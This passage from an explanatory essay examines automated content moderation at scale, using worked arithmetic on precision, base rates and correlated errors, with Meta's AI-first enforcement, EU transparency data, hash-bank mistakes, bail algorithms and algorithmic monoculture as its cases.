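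Similar mistakes continued. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers fifteen posts from October and November 2024 by users in eleven countries. Six had drawings that explained symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four told personal stories with photographs. Meta had removed all fifteen and restored them once the Board asked. Fifteen appeals cannot provide an error rate, and the Board did not specify whether software or people had removed the posts. The removals do show that the 2021 fix did not prevent every such mistake, even on posts with hashtags such as #breastcancer.

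### Meta's AI-first enforcement

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that it would hand much more of this work to AI, a change it expected to take several years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models. Meta (2026) said they would take on repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as scams and drug sales. The company would rely less on outside vendors, although some people would still review content.

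According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and requires the model to meet accuracy benchmarks. It promises to switch to AI-first enforcement only once the new technology consistently does better than the current systems on every test. After deployment, staff monitor the model's accuracy and can adjust it.

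Whether a new model is better than the old system depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. Suppose the new model makes 100 fewer wrongful removals but misses 50 more violations. It is better if both mistakes count equally, but worse if a missed violation counts four times as much, because the 50 misses then outweigh the 100 removals by 200 to 100. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) noted that Meta's favourable comparisons with human reviewers came from internal tests, with no published definition of an error and no independent check.

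Meta says that people will still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. On its policy site, Meta describes people as "making the final decision" on those appeals, but in the announcement it gives them only "a key role". Meta does not promise a human reviewer to everyone who appeals over a single post. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that even people appealing against a wrongful ban often encountered more AI.

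Leaving complex decisions to people also requires a way to recognise which decisions are complex. If only cases with middling scores go to a reviewer, a post like the Brazilian one may never get there, because the nudity in it was clear.

The rollout seems to be moving faster than "several years" suggests. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review. Heise's summary of that report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), gives a target of nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. One insider quoted by The Decoder said there was too little oversight for such a rapid change.

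Language models handle satire and changing slang better than older classifiers, and they can combine clues that look harmless separately. Meta says its systems recognised an account takeover from a login at a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. It says they also identified a fake sporting goods shop from a genuine logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. In October 2026 the company announced a language model that looks for advertisements that seem innocent but direct people to child abuse material elsewhere, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026).

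In most of these examples, as in card fraud, a fact settles the matter, such as whether a shop is fake. They are weaker evidence about threats, satire or hate speech, where the difficulty is in interpreting the category. Meta also says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but this does not show how well they judge posts in those languages. Employees quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, said that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up.

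## What small error rates produce across billions of cases

A platform can estimate how many mistakes a classifier will make in a day from four numbers: how many posts it scores, the base rate of violations, the recall, and the false positive rate (the share of innocent posts the system acts on). Suppose a platform receives a billion posts a day and 0.1 per cent of them break its rules. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent posts, and the platform removes every flagged post.

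| | Violating posts | Innocent posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System removes | 900,000 | 999,000 | 1,899,000 |
| System leaves up | 100,000 | 998,001,000 | 998,101,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The platform makes 900,000 correct removals and 999,000 wrongful ones, so its precision is about 47 per cent. Its accuracy is 99.89 per cent, slightly below the 99.90 per cent it would achieve by removing nothing.

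Precision is low because innocent posts outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so even a tiny share of them is a large number. In this example, more than half of removals are wrong, even though the system wrongly flags only one innocent post in a thousand. The two rates are easy to confuse.

If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The next table keeps the classifier the same and changes only the base rate.

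| Base rate | Correct removals per billion posts | Wrongful removals per billion posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000,000 | 500,000 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90,000,000 | 900,000 | 99.0% |
| 1% | 9,000,000 | 990,000 | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 900,000 | 999,000 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 90,000 | 999,900 | 8.3% |

This classifier's precision falls as violations become rarer. An engineer who tested it on equal numbers of violating and innocent posts would measure a precision of 99.9 per cent, and might expect the same in use, even though violations are rarer there.

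Rearranging the formula gives the false positive rate that a platform needs for a chosen precision P:

f = πr(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P).

For a precision of 95 per cent in the original example, f must be about 0.0047 per cent, or one innocent post in 21,000. The classifier would have to flag innocent posts 21 times less often while still catching 90 per cent of violations. Raising the threshold lowers f, but it also lowers recall, which reduces the f needed for the same precision. At a recall of 60 per cent, f would have to be about 0.0032 per cent.

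The difference also matters to ordinary users. Someone who posts ten innocent items a day would lose three or four a year at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, but only about one every six years at 0.0047 per cent.

### Meta's count of its own mistakes

People produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta reported that it removed less than 1 per cent of them, and less than 0.1 per cent by mistake. It put precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram. The same mistakes therefore made up about one in ten removals but affected fewer than one in a thousand items.

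Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* has a section for total wrongful removals. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that there were more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, or about 570,000 a day across both. These counts are consistent with the reported precision. If at most a tenth of Facebook's removals were wrongful, 36.5 million wrongful removals would imply at least 365 million removals in total, which is plausible because Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter.

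These figures are better than those in the invented example. If "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, then 52.7 million mistakes are at most about 0.026 per cent of everything posted, roughly a quarter of the false positive rate assumed above. The assumed base rate is closer to what Meta measures. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07 to 0.08 per cent of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content made up 0.20 to 0.21 per cent. These percentages are only a rough guide to the base rate, because they count views rather than posts and exclude whatever Meta removed before anyone saw it.

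By mid-2026, precision averaged around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram. If Instagram removed about 125 million items every quarter, raising precision from 87 to 92 per cent would cut wrongful removals from about 16 million to 10 million a quarter. A quarterly average can also obscure sudden jumps in the total, such as when a software fault in late 2025 briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives.

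### Adding up the policy areas

To estimate the total, Meta first estimates precision separately for narrower parts of each platform, such as one policy area. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes the calculation in words, which amount to

false positives = Σ Vᵢ × (1 − Pᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the number of items removed in area i and Pᵢ is the precision there.

Suppose Facebook removes 300 million items for spam with a precision of 95 per cent, and 8 million for violence and incitement with a precision of 70 per cent. The volumes match the scale that Meta gives for the two areas, but the precisions are invented. Facebook would wrongly remove 15 million items for spam and 2.4 million for violence and incitement, a total of 17.4 million, and its overall precision would be 94.4 per cent. Applying that overall figure to violence and incitement would give an estimate of about 450,000 wrongful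 removals, less than a fifth of the 2.4 million.

The overall figure would still give the right total if it weighted each area by its volume, but it doesn't show where the mistakes are. A post about a train that might be a threat belongs to the small, difficult area, while the platform's average precision mostly reflects spam. Meta's method also has this problem to some extent. When an area has too few sampled items for a reliable estimate, the company uses the precision of the next larger grouping, so the rarest kinds of removal are the most likely to have a figure based on a broader group.

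### Accuracy, precision and recall in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send a statement of reasons to a public database when they restrict a user's content. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. Facebook filed 184 million, and TikTok and Pinterest filed 169 million each. X and LinkedIn filed about 400,000 combined.

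Very large platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated systems are. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own, compiled by Trujillo and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | below 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | below 2% |
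| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 75% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | none fits |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 60% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100 per cent even though its systems missed nearly half of the violations. Suppose 1,000 posts in every million violate the rules. The systems catch 520 of them and miss 480. At 96 per cent precision, they also wrongly remove about 22 posts. That is 502 mistakes in a million decisions, or 99.95 per cent accuracy.

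YouTube's figures are more extreme. Its systems found only about one violation in 670 (a recall of 0.0015), yet their accuracy was 98.9 per cent. A program that did nothing would have had the same accuracy to two decimal places. The recall is so low that YouTube may have counted violations unusually, for instance by treating everything that people, including users, found first as a miss. The figure therefore does not establish that nearly all harmful videos stay up.

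The implied base rates show why the rows are hard to compare. For every violating case, a system makes 1 − r misses and r(1 − P)/P wrongful removals. Multiplying their sum by the base rate gives the share of all cases that it got wrong, which is 1 minus the accuracy A. So

π = (1 − A) / (1 − r + r(1 − P)/P).

If each platform calculated its three figures on one set of cases, about three-quarters of X's cases were violations, and nearly all of TikTok's were. Few posts on any platform's ordinary feed can be violations, so X and TikTok probably measured their systems on posts already flagged as suspicious. Facebook's and YouTube's figures look more like measurements on all posts. Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of cases, whatever share of them were violations.

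X's published precision of 99.8 per cent does not transfer to a stream of posts with a different base rate of violations. X's figures imply that its systems flagged about 0.6 per cent of the innocent cases in the set. If they flagged the same share in a stream with one violation per thousand posts, precision would be about 14 per cent. X may never run them that way, and innocent posts in an ordinary stream are probably easier to recognise than ones that already looked suspicious.

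Meta's own two sets of figures differ because they cover different decisions. Its EU precision of 96 per cent for Facebook and 97 per cent for Instagram is for automated systems in the Union's official languages. The global figures of 91 and 92 per cent cover a later period and combine automated systems and human reviewers, in languages from around the world. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes them as including the majority of enforcement actions. The gap could mean that the automated systems are more precise than the reviewers, but it could equally come from weaker performance outside Europe's languages or from a different mix of policy areas.

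### How many decisions are automatic

An earlier study of the EU database, *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025), found that platforms enforced the "vast majority" of moderation decisions automatically. It analysed 439 million statements from the same eight platforms between September 2023 and January 2024. TikTok, which relied heavily on automation, filed 235 million of them, so the result depends a great deal on one company.

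Later figures vary with who is counting and what they count as automatic. TikTok marked 91 per cent of its statements in the second half of 2025 as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta reports extensive automation elsewhere. By September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements over 180 days from 367 platforms of all kinds, 43 per cent of them fully automated. Unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information were among the most common violations, so many of these decisions concerned shop listings rather than speech. The lower percentage therefore does not show that social media companies have returned to human decisions.

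The eight social media platforms filed about 3.6 million statements a day in the earlier period and 3.4 million a day in late 2025, so enforcement did not grow on this measure. Platforms file a statement only when they impose a restriction, so the count omits decisions in which a classifier scores a post and leaves it up. Most of the growth that automation makes possible is in decisions of this kind.

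### Why cheap decisions multiply

A lower cost per case makes weaker suspicions worth pursuing, as with Robodebt's automatic letters. Suppose it costs 10 cents for a person to check a post, and one post in a thousand is a violation. Checking posts at random then pays only if catching a violation is worth more than 100 dollars. If one in five posts reported by users is a violation, checking those pays if catching one is worth more than 50 cents. So a platform that relies on people will mostly check what users report. With a classifier that costs 0.001 cents a post, checking every post pays even if catching a violation is worth little more than a cent. Papaevangelou and Votta mention saving the cost of human reviewers as one purpose of automated moderation.

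The table compares the two arrangements for a platform with a billion posts and a million violations a day. In the first, users report a million posts, 200,000 of them violations, and reviewers decide 95 per cent of the reported posts correctly. In the second, the classifier from the first example scores every post.

| | People check reported posts | Classifier checks all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts judged | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
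| Violations removed | 190,000 | 900,000 |
| Violations left up | 810,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 40,000 | 999,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 50,000 | 1,099,000 |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 5% | 0.11% |

The classifier's error rate is about 45 times lower than the reviewers', but it makes 1,000 times as many decisions, so wrong decisions rise 22-fold. Wrongful removals rise 25-fold. Most of the people who lose a post under the classifier would never have come to a reviewer's attention under the other arrangement.

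The total number of errors falls whenever the error rate drops by a larger factor than the number of decisions grows. Meta says that its new AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with an error rate more than 60 per cent lower. Meta ran the test and reported the results itself, but they are plausible. If removals doubled and the share of wrongful ones fell to 40 per cent of its former level, there would be 20 per cent fewer wrongful removals. The risk of more errors is greatest where a platform starts judging posts that nobody looked at before.

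Meta's cutback in moderation in 2025 shows the same relationship in the other direction. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The company then began waiting for a user's report before acting on less severe violations, and its mistakes in the United States fell by half. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that removals also fell, by as much as 50 per cent. If both halved, the share of removals that were mistaken stayed the same, and mistakes fell only because Meta removed less. This is only a possible reading, because the two figures do not cover exactly the same content. By the next quarter, weekly mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75 per cent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), which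 suggests that the share of mistaken removals was probably falling as well.

Meta also changed its rules in January 2025. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, pointed out that the new definitions of a violation make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. It added that a higher threshold for what counts as a violation reduces the number of violations even if people post the same things.

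### Setting the errors against the harm prevented

In the comparison above, the classifier removes 710,000 more violations a day than the reviewers but also makes 959,000 more wrongful removals, or about 1.35 for each extra violation caught. Leaving aside the cost of the checks, the change does more good than harm if missing a violation is more than about 1.35 times as bad as removing an innocent post.

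For some kinds of content, almost everyone would accept that trade. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97 per cent of it before anyone reported it, according to The New Indian Express. It also removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. A system that waited for complaints would have left much of this material up for longer, and children and scam victims often cannot complain in time. Papaevangelou and Votta found that automated enforcement was also much faster, whereas TikTok's decisions specific to France, which relied more on manual detection, had a median delay of over 30 days.

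Many people would reject the same trade for a rude comment, since missing one does less harm than silencing someone who broke no rule. The count of enforcement actions also mixes judgement with simpler work. Papaevangelou and Votta explain that platforms find much terrorist and copyrighted material by matching files against a list of known items. This matching is close to a routine operation, so its success is little reason to automate the interpretation of threats.

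Wrongful removals also vary in how much harm they do, so counting them does not measure the total harm. Monitor's *Uporabniki Instagrama lažno obtoženi otroške zlorabe* reports the BBC's account of two British men whom Instagram wrongly accused in 2025 of breaking its rules on child sexual abuse. Both lost their Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts. One lost more than a decade of memories and the other an important business opportunity. Meta restored the accounts and apologised after the BBC intervened. Missed violations do the most harm in this policy area, but false accusations are also especially damaging there, so a platform cannot set a very low threshold for removal and ignore the harm to people it wrongly accuses.

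Meta's false positive volume would not include these bans, because it covers pieces of content, not accounts. Meta reported taking action against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Most of these accounts probably had no genuine user, but if one in a thousand did, Meta's action would have affected about 1.8 million people in six months.

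A platform can reduce wrongful removals by limiting which posts it checks. If the classifier from the first example scored only the million posts that users report, the base rate would be 20 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. It would correctly remove 180,000 posts and wrongly remove 800, for a precision of 99.6 per cent. The real precision would be lower, because innocent posts that attract reports tend to look more like violations than other innocent posts do. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the innocent posts reported, precision would be 82 per cent. But 820,000 violations a day would stay up. That may be tolerable for insults but would not be for child abuse material, which is why Meta's policy of waiting for a report applies only to less severe violations.

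## Why automated errors repeat

Suppose a team of a thousand moderators and a program each get one post in a hundred wrong. The moderators' mistakes are spread across many kinds of posts because different people misread different things, while the program tends to get the same kinds wrong until someone changes it. The program's mistakes can keep affecting the same users, and a single fault can cause a huge number of them in one day.

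### Noise and systematic error

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on like cases, whereas systematic error goes the same way each time a certain kind of case appears. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made the contrast widely known in their book *Noise* (2021). Squaring the errors separates the two. If several people each give an answer xᵢ to a question whose right answer is t, and their answers average x̄, then

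average of (xᵢ − t)² = (x̄ − t)² + average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

On the right-hand side, (x̄ − t)² is the contribution of systematic error, and the rest is noise.

Suppose three insurance adjusters value damage worth 10,000 at 8,000, 11,000 and 14,000. Their average is 11,000. Counting in thousands, their mean squared error is 7, of which systematic error contributes 1² = 1 and noise contributes (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. A program that values every such claim at 12,000 has no noise and a lower mean squared error, 2² = 4, although the insurer now overpays by 2,000 a claim instead of 1,000 on average. The claimants may still prefer the program, since the one who received 8,000 gains nothing from the 14,000 paid to someone else.

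Courts provide some of the clearest evidence of noise. When a court assigns asylum cases at random, each judge should receive a similar mix over many cases. If one judge grants 20 per cent of applications and a colleague grants 60 per cent, the difference must come mainly from the judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that studies of asylum and immigration cases have found extreme variation among judges despite random assignment. Some judges also seem to expect outcomes to even out, which makes them more likely to decide the next case the opposite way. Part of the variation reflects different views about whether wrongly granting or wrongly refusing an application is worse, which is not irrational. But the applicant's result depends on who hears the case, and comparing grant rates does not show which judge is right.

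Software removes much of this variation, because a program with fixed settings normally gives the same answer to the same input. Meta lists better consistency among the benefits of its AI enforcement. Some arbitrariness remains in the choice of program. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on models that perform about equally well overall but can disagree on individual cases. Developers choose between such models partly by accident, for instance through the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training.

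Suppose two fraud models each get 5 per cent of claims wrong but disagree on 6 per cent. The outcome for people in that 6 per cent depends on which model the agency happened to install. Human reviewers would have given each person a separate chance of a correct decision, but the agency's arbitrary choice of model settles all these cases and every later case like them, which turns random error into systematic error.

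### Whether machines make fewer errors

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a well-known comparison involving judges who decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial. Bail suits such a comparison because the law required these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested. In sentencing, a judge also weighs punishment and deterrence, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may have had another purpose.

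Researchers can see whether a released defendant missed a court date, but not what a jailed one would have done if released, just as a lender can't see whether a borrower it refused would have repaid. It is risky to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, because the judge may have jailed them for something the records leave out.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared the program with judges by using the random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80 out of another 100. The two groups of 100 should be alike on average. Researchers can let the program choose ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, then compare the number of offences among the remaining 80 with the number among the strict judge's 80. They know what the remaining 80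 did because the lenient judge released them all. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team had to simulate outcomes under different assumptions.

The simulations suggested that the program could cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. The judges' mistakes were partly systematic. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to jail low-risk people accused of serious ones. Noise seems to have mattered too. A model trained only to predict the judges' decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime, probably because it kept what their decisions had in common and dropped the variation from case to case.

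Later studies are less favourable to algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Ashesh Rambachan (2024), who used the same data with weaker assumptions about the judges' aims and estimated that at least 20 per cent of them made systematic mistakes. Letting an algorithm decide only the kinds of cases in which judges erred systematically was better than leaving every case to judges. Whether it was better to let the algorithm decide every case depended on how one weighed the two kinds of error. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) tested the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score used in American courts, and found that its recommendations misclassified more defendants than the judges did and produced more false positives. In laboratory studies, members of the public sometimes matched the algorithm and sometimes did worse.

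In the bail research, a carefully built model did better than judges in simulation, but a cruder model in real use did worse than judges. These results do not support a general claim that machines make fewer errors than people.

Much of the public evidence on moderation is self-reported, like Meta's comparison of AI with its reviewers on adult solicitation. Meta also says that one of its systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught, and that AI cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80 per cent. Neither figure is an error rate. The count of stopped attempts leaves out false alarms, and user reports can fall for reasons other than fewer impersonators.

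### How a small correlation adds up

Even a reliable figure for the average error rate would leave open whether the errors occur together. Suppose a system makes n decisions, each with a probability p of being wrong. The expected number of errors is np however the errors are related. If they are independent, the variance of the total is np(1 − p). If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, each pair adds to the variance, which becomes

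variance = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far the total number of errors tends to be from its average, is the square root of the variance. A million decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, produce 10,000 errors on average.

| Pairwise correlation | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | about 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 1,000 |
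| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 9,950 |

A correlation of 0.01 between errors would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two decisions. But a million decisions form about 500 billion pairs, and their small contributions to the variance add up. If errors are independent, going from a million decisions to a billion shrinks the standard deviation of the number of errors from 1 per cent of the average to 0.03 per cent, but with a correlation of 0.01 it stays at about 99.5 per cent.

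This correlation can arise when a program works normally on 99 days out of 100 and badly on one. If it gets 0.9 per cent of decisions wrong on ordinary days and 10.9 per cent on the bad day, it makes 9,000 errors on each ordinary day and 109,000 on the bad one. The average is still 10,000 a day. Someone who tested the program on an ordinary day would see an error rate slightly lower than the true average and have no warning of the bad day.

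Human errors are also correlated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. A wrong instruction from head office can also mislead a whole department. But staff have to read and apply the instruction, and some will misunderstand it or object, whereas a faulty update to a program can affect every decision from the moment it goes live.

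Meta blamed a bug for the brief period in late 2025 when its false positives more than doubled. An increase that large needs a common cause. Meta had averaged roughly 570,000 wrongful removals a day in the previous quarter. If these had been independent of one another, the standard deviation of the daily count would have been about 755, and a rise of even 3,000 would have been very rare.

If wrongful removals doubled for three days, Meta would have made about 1.7 million extra, only 3 per cent of the previous quarter's total. Meta could truthfully say that its rate of mistakes had otherwise remained consistent.

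### The Colombian police cartoon

A single wrong decision can also repeat without any software fault. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest as a comment. It showed three officers beating a figure on the ground with batons, above words that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". The comment received three views in 16 months. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta removed it in January 2022 because the picture matched an entry in a Media Matching Service bank.

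These banks store pictures and videos that reviewers have already judged. The system works in four steps:

1. A reviewer decides that a picture breaks a rule and proposes it for the bank.
2. Software converts the picture into a string of data called a hash.
3. The system compares the hashes of new uploads, and in some banks of older posts, with the stored ones.
4. When it finds a match, it takes the action set for that bank, such as deletion or a warning screen.

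A reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of content linked to criminal organisations, although it broke none of Meta's rules. The system then matched copies correctly and removed them across the platform. The Board called the result extremely disproportionate given the number of removals, but Meta did not allow it to publish that number.

Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before a picture went into this type of bank. How much protection that gives depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each wrongly flags harmless pictures with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both flag the same one is

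p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two reviewers each misjudge 2 per cent of harmless pictures and their errors are independent, both will misjudge one harmless picture in 2,500. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both will misjudge about one in 230. For example, a drawing that imitates an official emblem and shows a beating could easily mislead two hurried reviewers in the same way.

Of the users whose copies Meta removed, 215 appealed and 210 won. The Colombian user lost because the reviewer upheld the removal under a different rule, the one against violence and incitement. The appeals included some noise, since a few reviewers judged the same picture differently. The bank applied the same decision each time, so it kept removing the cartoon while reviewers were restoring it in almost every appeal.

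The high success rate set off an alert to Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but the picture was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties on the users' accounts.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes some remedies. One is an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals so that staff can review the entry. Some established banks can flag heavily appealed entries within 48 hours. If a wrong entry removes 100 copies a day, correcting it after two days limits the total to 200 removals, compared with 3,000 after a month. Meta declined to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that figures for one component would give an incomplete picture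 because later steps in the system may fix earlier mistakes. In the Colombian case, the later steps fixed individual removals but left the entry in place.

### Second attempts, exploits and corrections

A person who gets a bad decision from one official can often try another. If five independent reviewers each wrongly reject a valid application one time in ten, all five will reject it only once in 100,000. If five offices use copies of one program with the same average error rate, all five will wrongly reject the same one in ten valid applications. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes several tries of this kind as closer to a single try.

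Errors can come from the training data or from chance within the training process. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand took an unusual route into the profession. A random sample of 1,000 past cases has about a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody like that. Every model trained on such a sample may reject these applicants, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified ones. Retraining on the same sample with a new random seed will not help. The developer needs about 4,600 cases to bring the chance of missing the group entirely below 1 per cent. Because the group is so small, the models can reject all of its members and still have high overall accuracy.

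Retraining with a new random seed can help if the data contain enough information and the error came from an unlucky seed. Cohen and colleagues prove this for replicable training methods, whose results depend mostly on the seed and very little on the training sample. Models trained this way with new seeds make mistakes on a given case almost as independently as models trained on new data would, so the chance that they all get the case wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

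But when a user resubmits a post, the same fixed model usually scores it again and gives the same result. Large language models often answer with some randomness, so a second run may come out differently, but rerunning doesn't help if the model misreads the post every time. New information, such as an explanation of a joke in the post, is more likely to correct the error, as is a reviewer who does not start from the machine's answer.

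The same consistency helps people who want to get around the rules. Suppose human reviewers catch 90 per cent of a scammer's advertisements, regardless of the wording. Out of 1,000 copies of one advertisement, about 100 get through. A program that catches 90 per cent of the possible wordings will stop either all 1,000 copies or none, depending on the wording. The scammer can test versions until one works, then reuse it and pass it on. The Oversight Board gives everyday examples of such evasion, including "unalive" for death, "c0vid" with a zero, and anti-vaccine Facebook groups that called themselves "dinner parties".

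Corrections spread as widely as errors, which is the main advantage of a shared system. When Meta finds a harmless picture in an enforcement bank, it can move the picture to an "ignore" bank, which protects every later copy. Its improvements to the handling of breast cancer posts changed the treatment of thousands of posts at once. To do the same with human reviewers, a company would have to retrain all of them and train new staff the same way. However, people already affected by an error still need a separate remedy.

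Learned classifiers are harder to correct than hash banks. Staff can delete one hash without affecting the others, but the research on equally accurate models that disagree suggests that retraining a classifier may change its decisions on posts unrelated to the problem. A wrong correction also spreads, so if someone put a real threat in an "ignore" bank, every copy of it would stay up.

### When many organisations use the same model

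Algorithmic monoculture extends the problem from one organisation to many. Hedden and Raghavan retell Kyle Behm's story from a book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Employer after employer rejected Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out in 2021 why firms might adopt one algorithm even when it leaves them worse off together. As Hedden and Raghavan explain it, the model works as follows:

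1. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same candidates, and chance decides which firm picks first.
2. There is a true ranking of the candidates, but the firms see it only through imperfect algorithms.
3. Each firm chooses between a private algorithm, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, and a more accurate public one.
4. The firm that picks first hires the candidate at the top of its ranking, and the other firm hires its highest-ranked candidate among those left.

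Two firms are each hiring one person, and each can use its own private algorithm or a public one. However accurate the private algorithms are, there is some higher accuracy of the public one at which each firm does better by using it, whatever its rival does. Yet at that accuracy, when both firms use the public algorithm, their two hires are worse on average than if both had used their private ones.

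For example, say three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A private algorithm ranks them correctly 38 per cent of the time, and each pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability. The public algorithm ranks them correctly 41 per cent of the time, and each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.46.

| Algorithms used | Average value of each firm's hire | Total |
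|---|---|---|
| Both private | 1.241 each | 2.483 |
| One public, one private | 1.277 with public, 1.229 with private | 2.505 |
| Both public | 1.236 each | 2.472 |

A firm does better with the public algorithm than with a private ranking, whether its rival uses a private ranking (1.277 against 1.241) or the public algorithm (1.236 against 1.229). Both firms therefore choose the public algorithm, and their total falls from 2.483 to 2.472, a loss of less than half of one per cent. When they share a ranking, the best candidate goes unhired whenever the algorithm puts her last, which happens 12.7 per cent of the time. With separate rankings, that figure is 11.6 per cent, because one firm can hire a candidate the other overlooked.

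### How similar the models are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from over 350 models to test whether firms can avoid the problem by buying from different suppliers. They counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, because any two accurate models will agree on many correct answers.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
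|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, every pair of models agreed more often than by chance. Models there agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and nearly 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. Two Helm models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

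Part of the overlap may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, which good models may choose for the same reason that people do. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Another likely cause is that developers follow convention. Ganesh and colleagues describe how developers adopt popular models and settings without checking whether they suit the task, which makes separately trained models behave alike.

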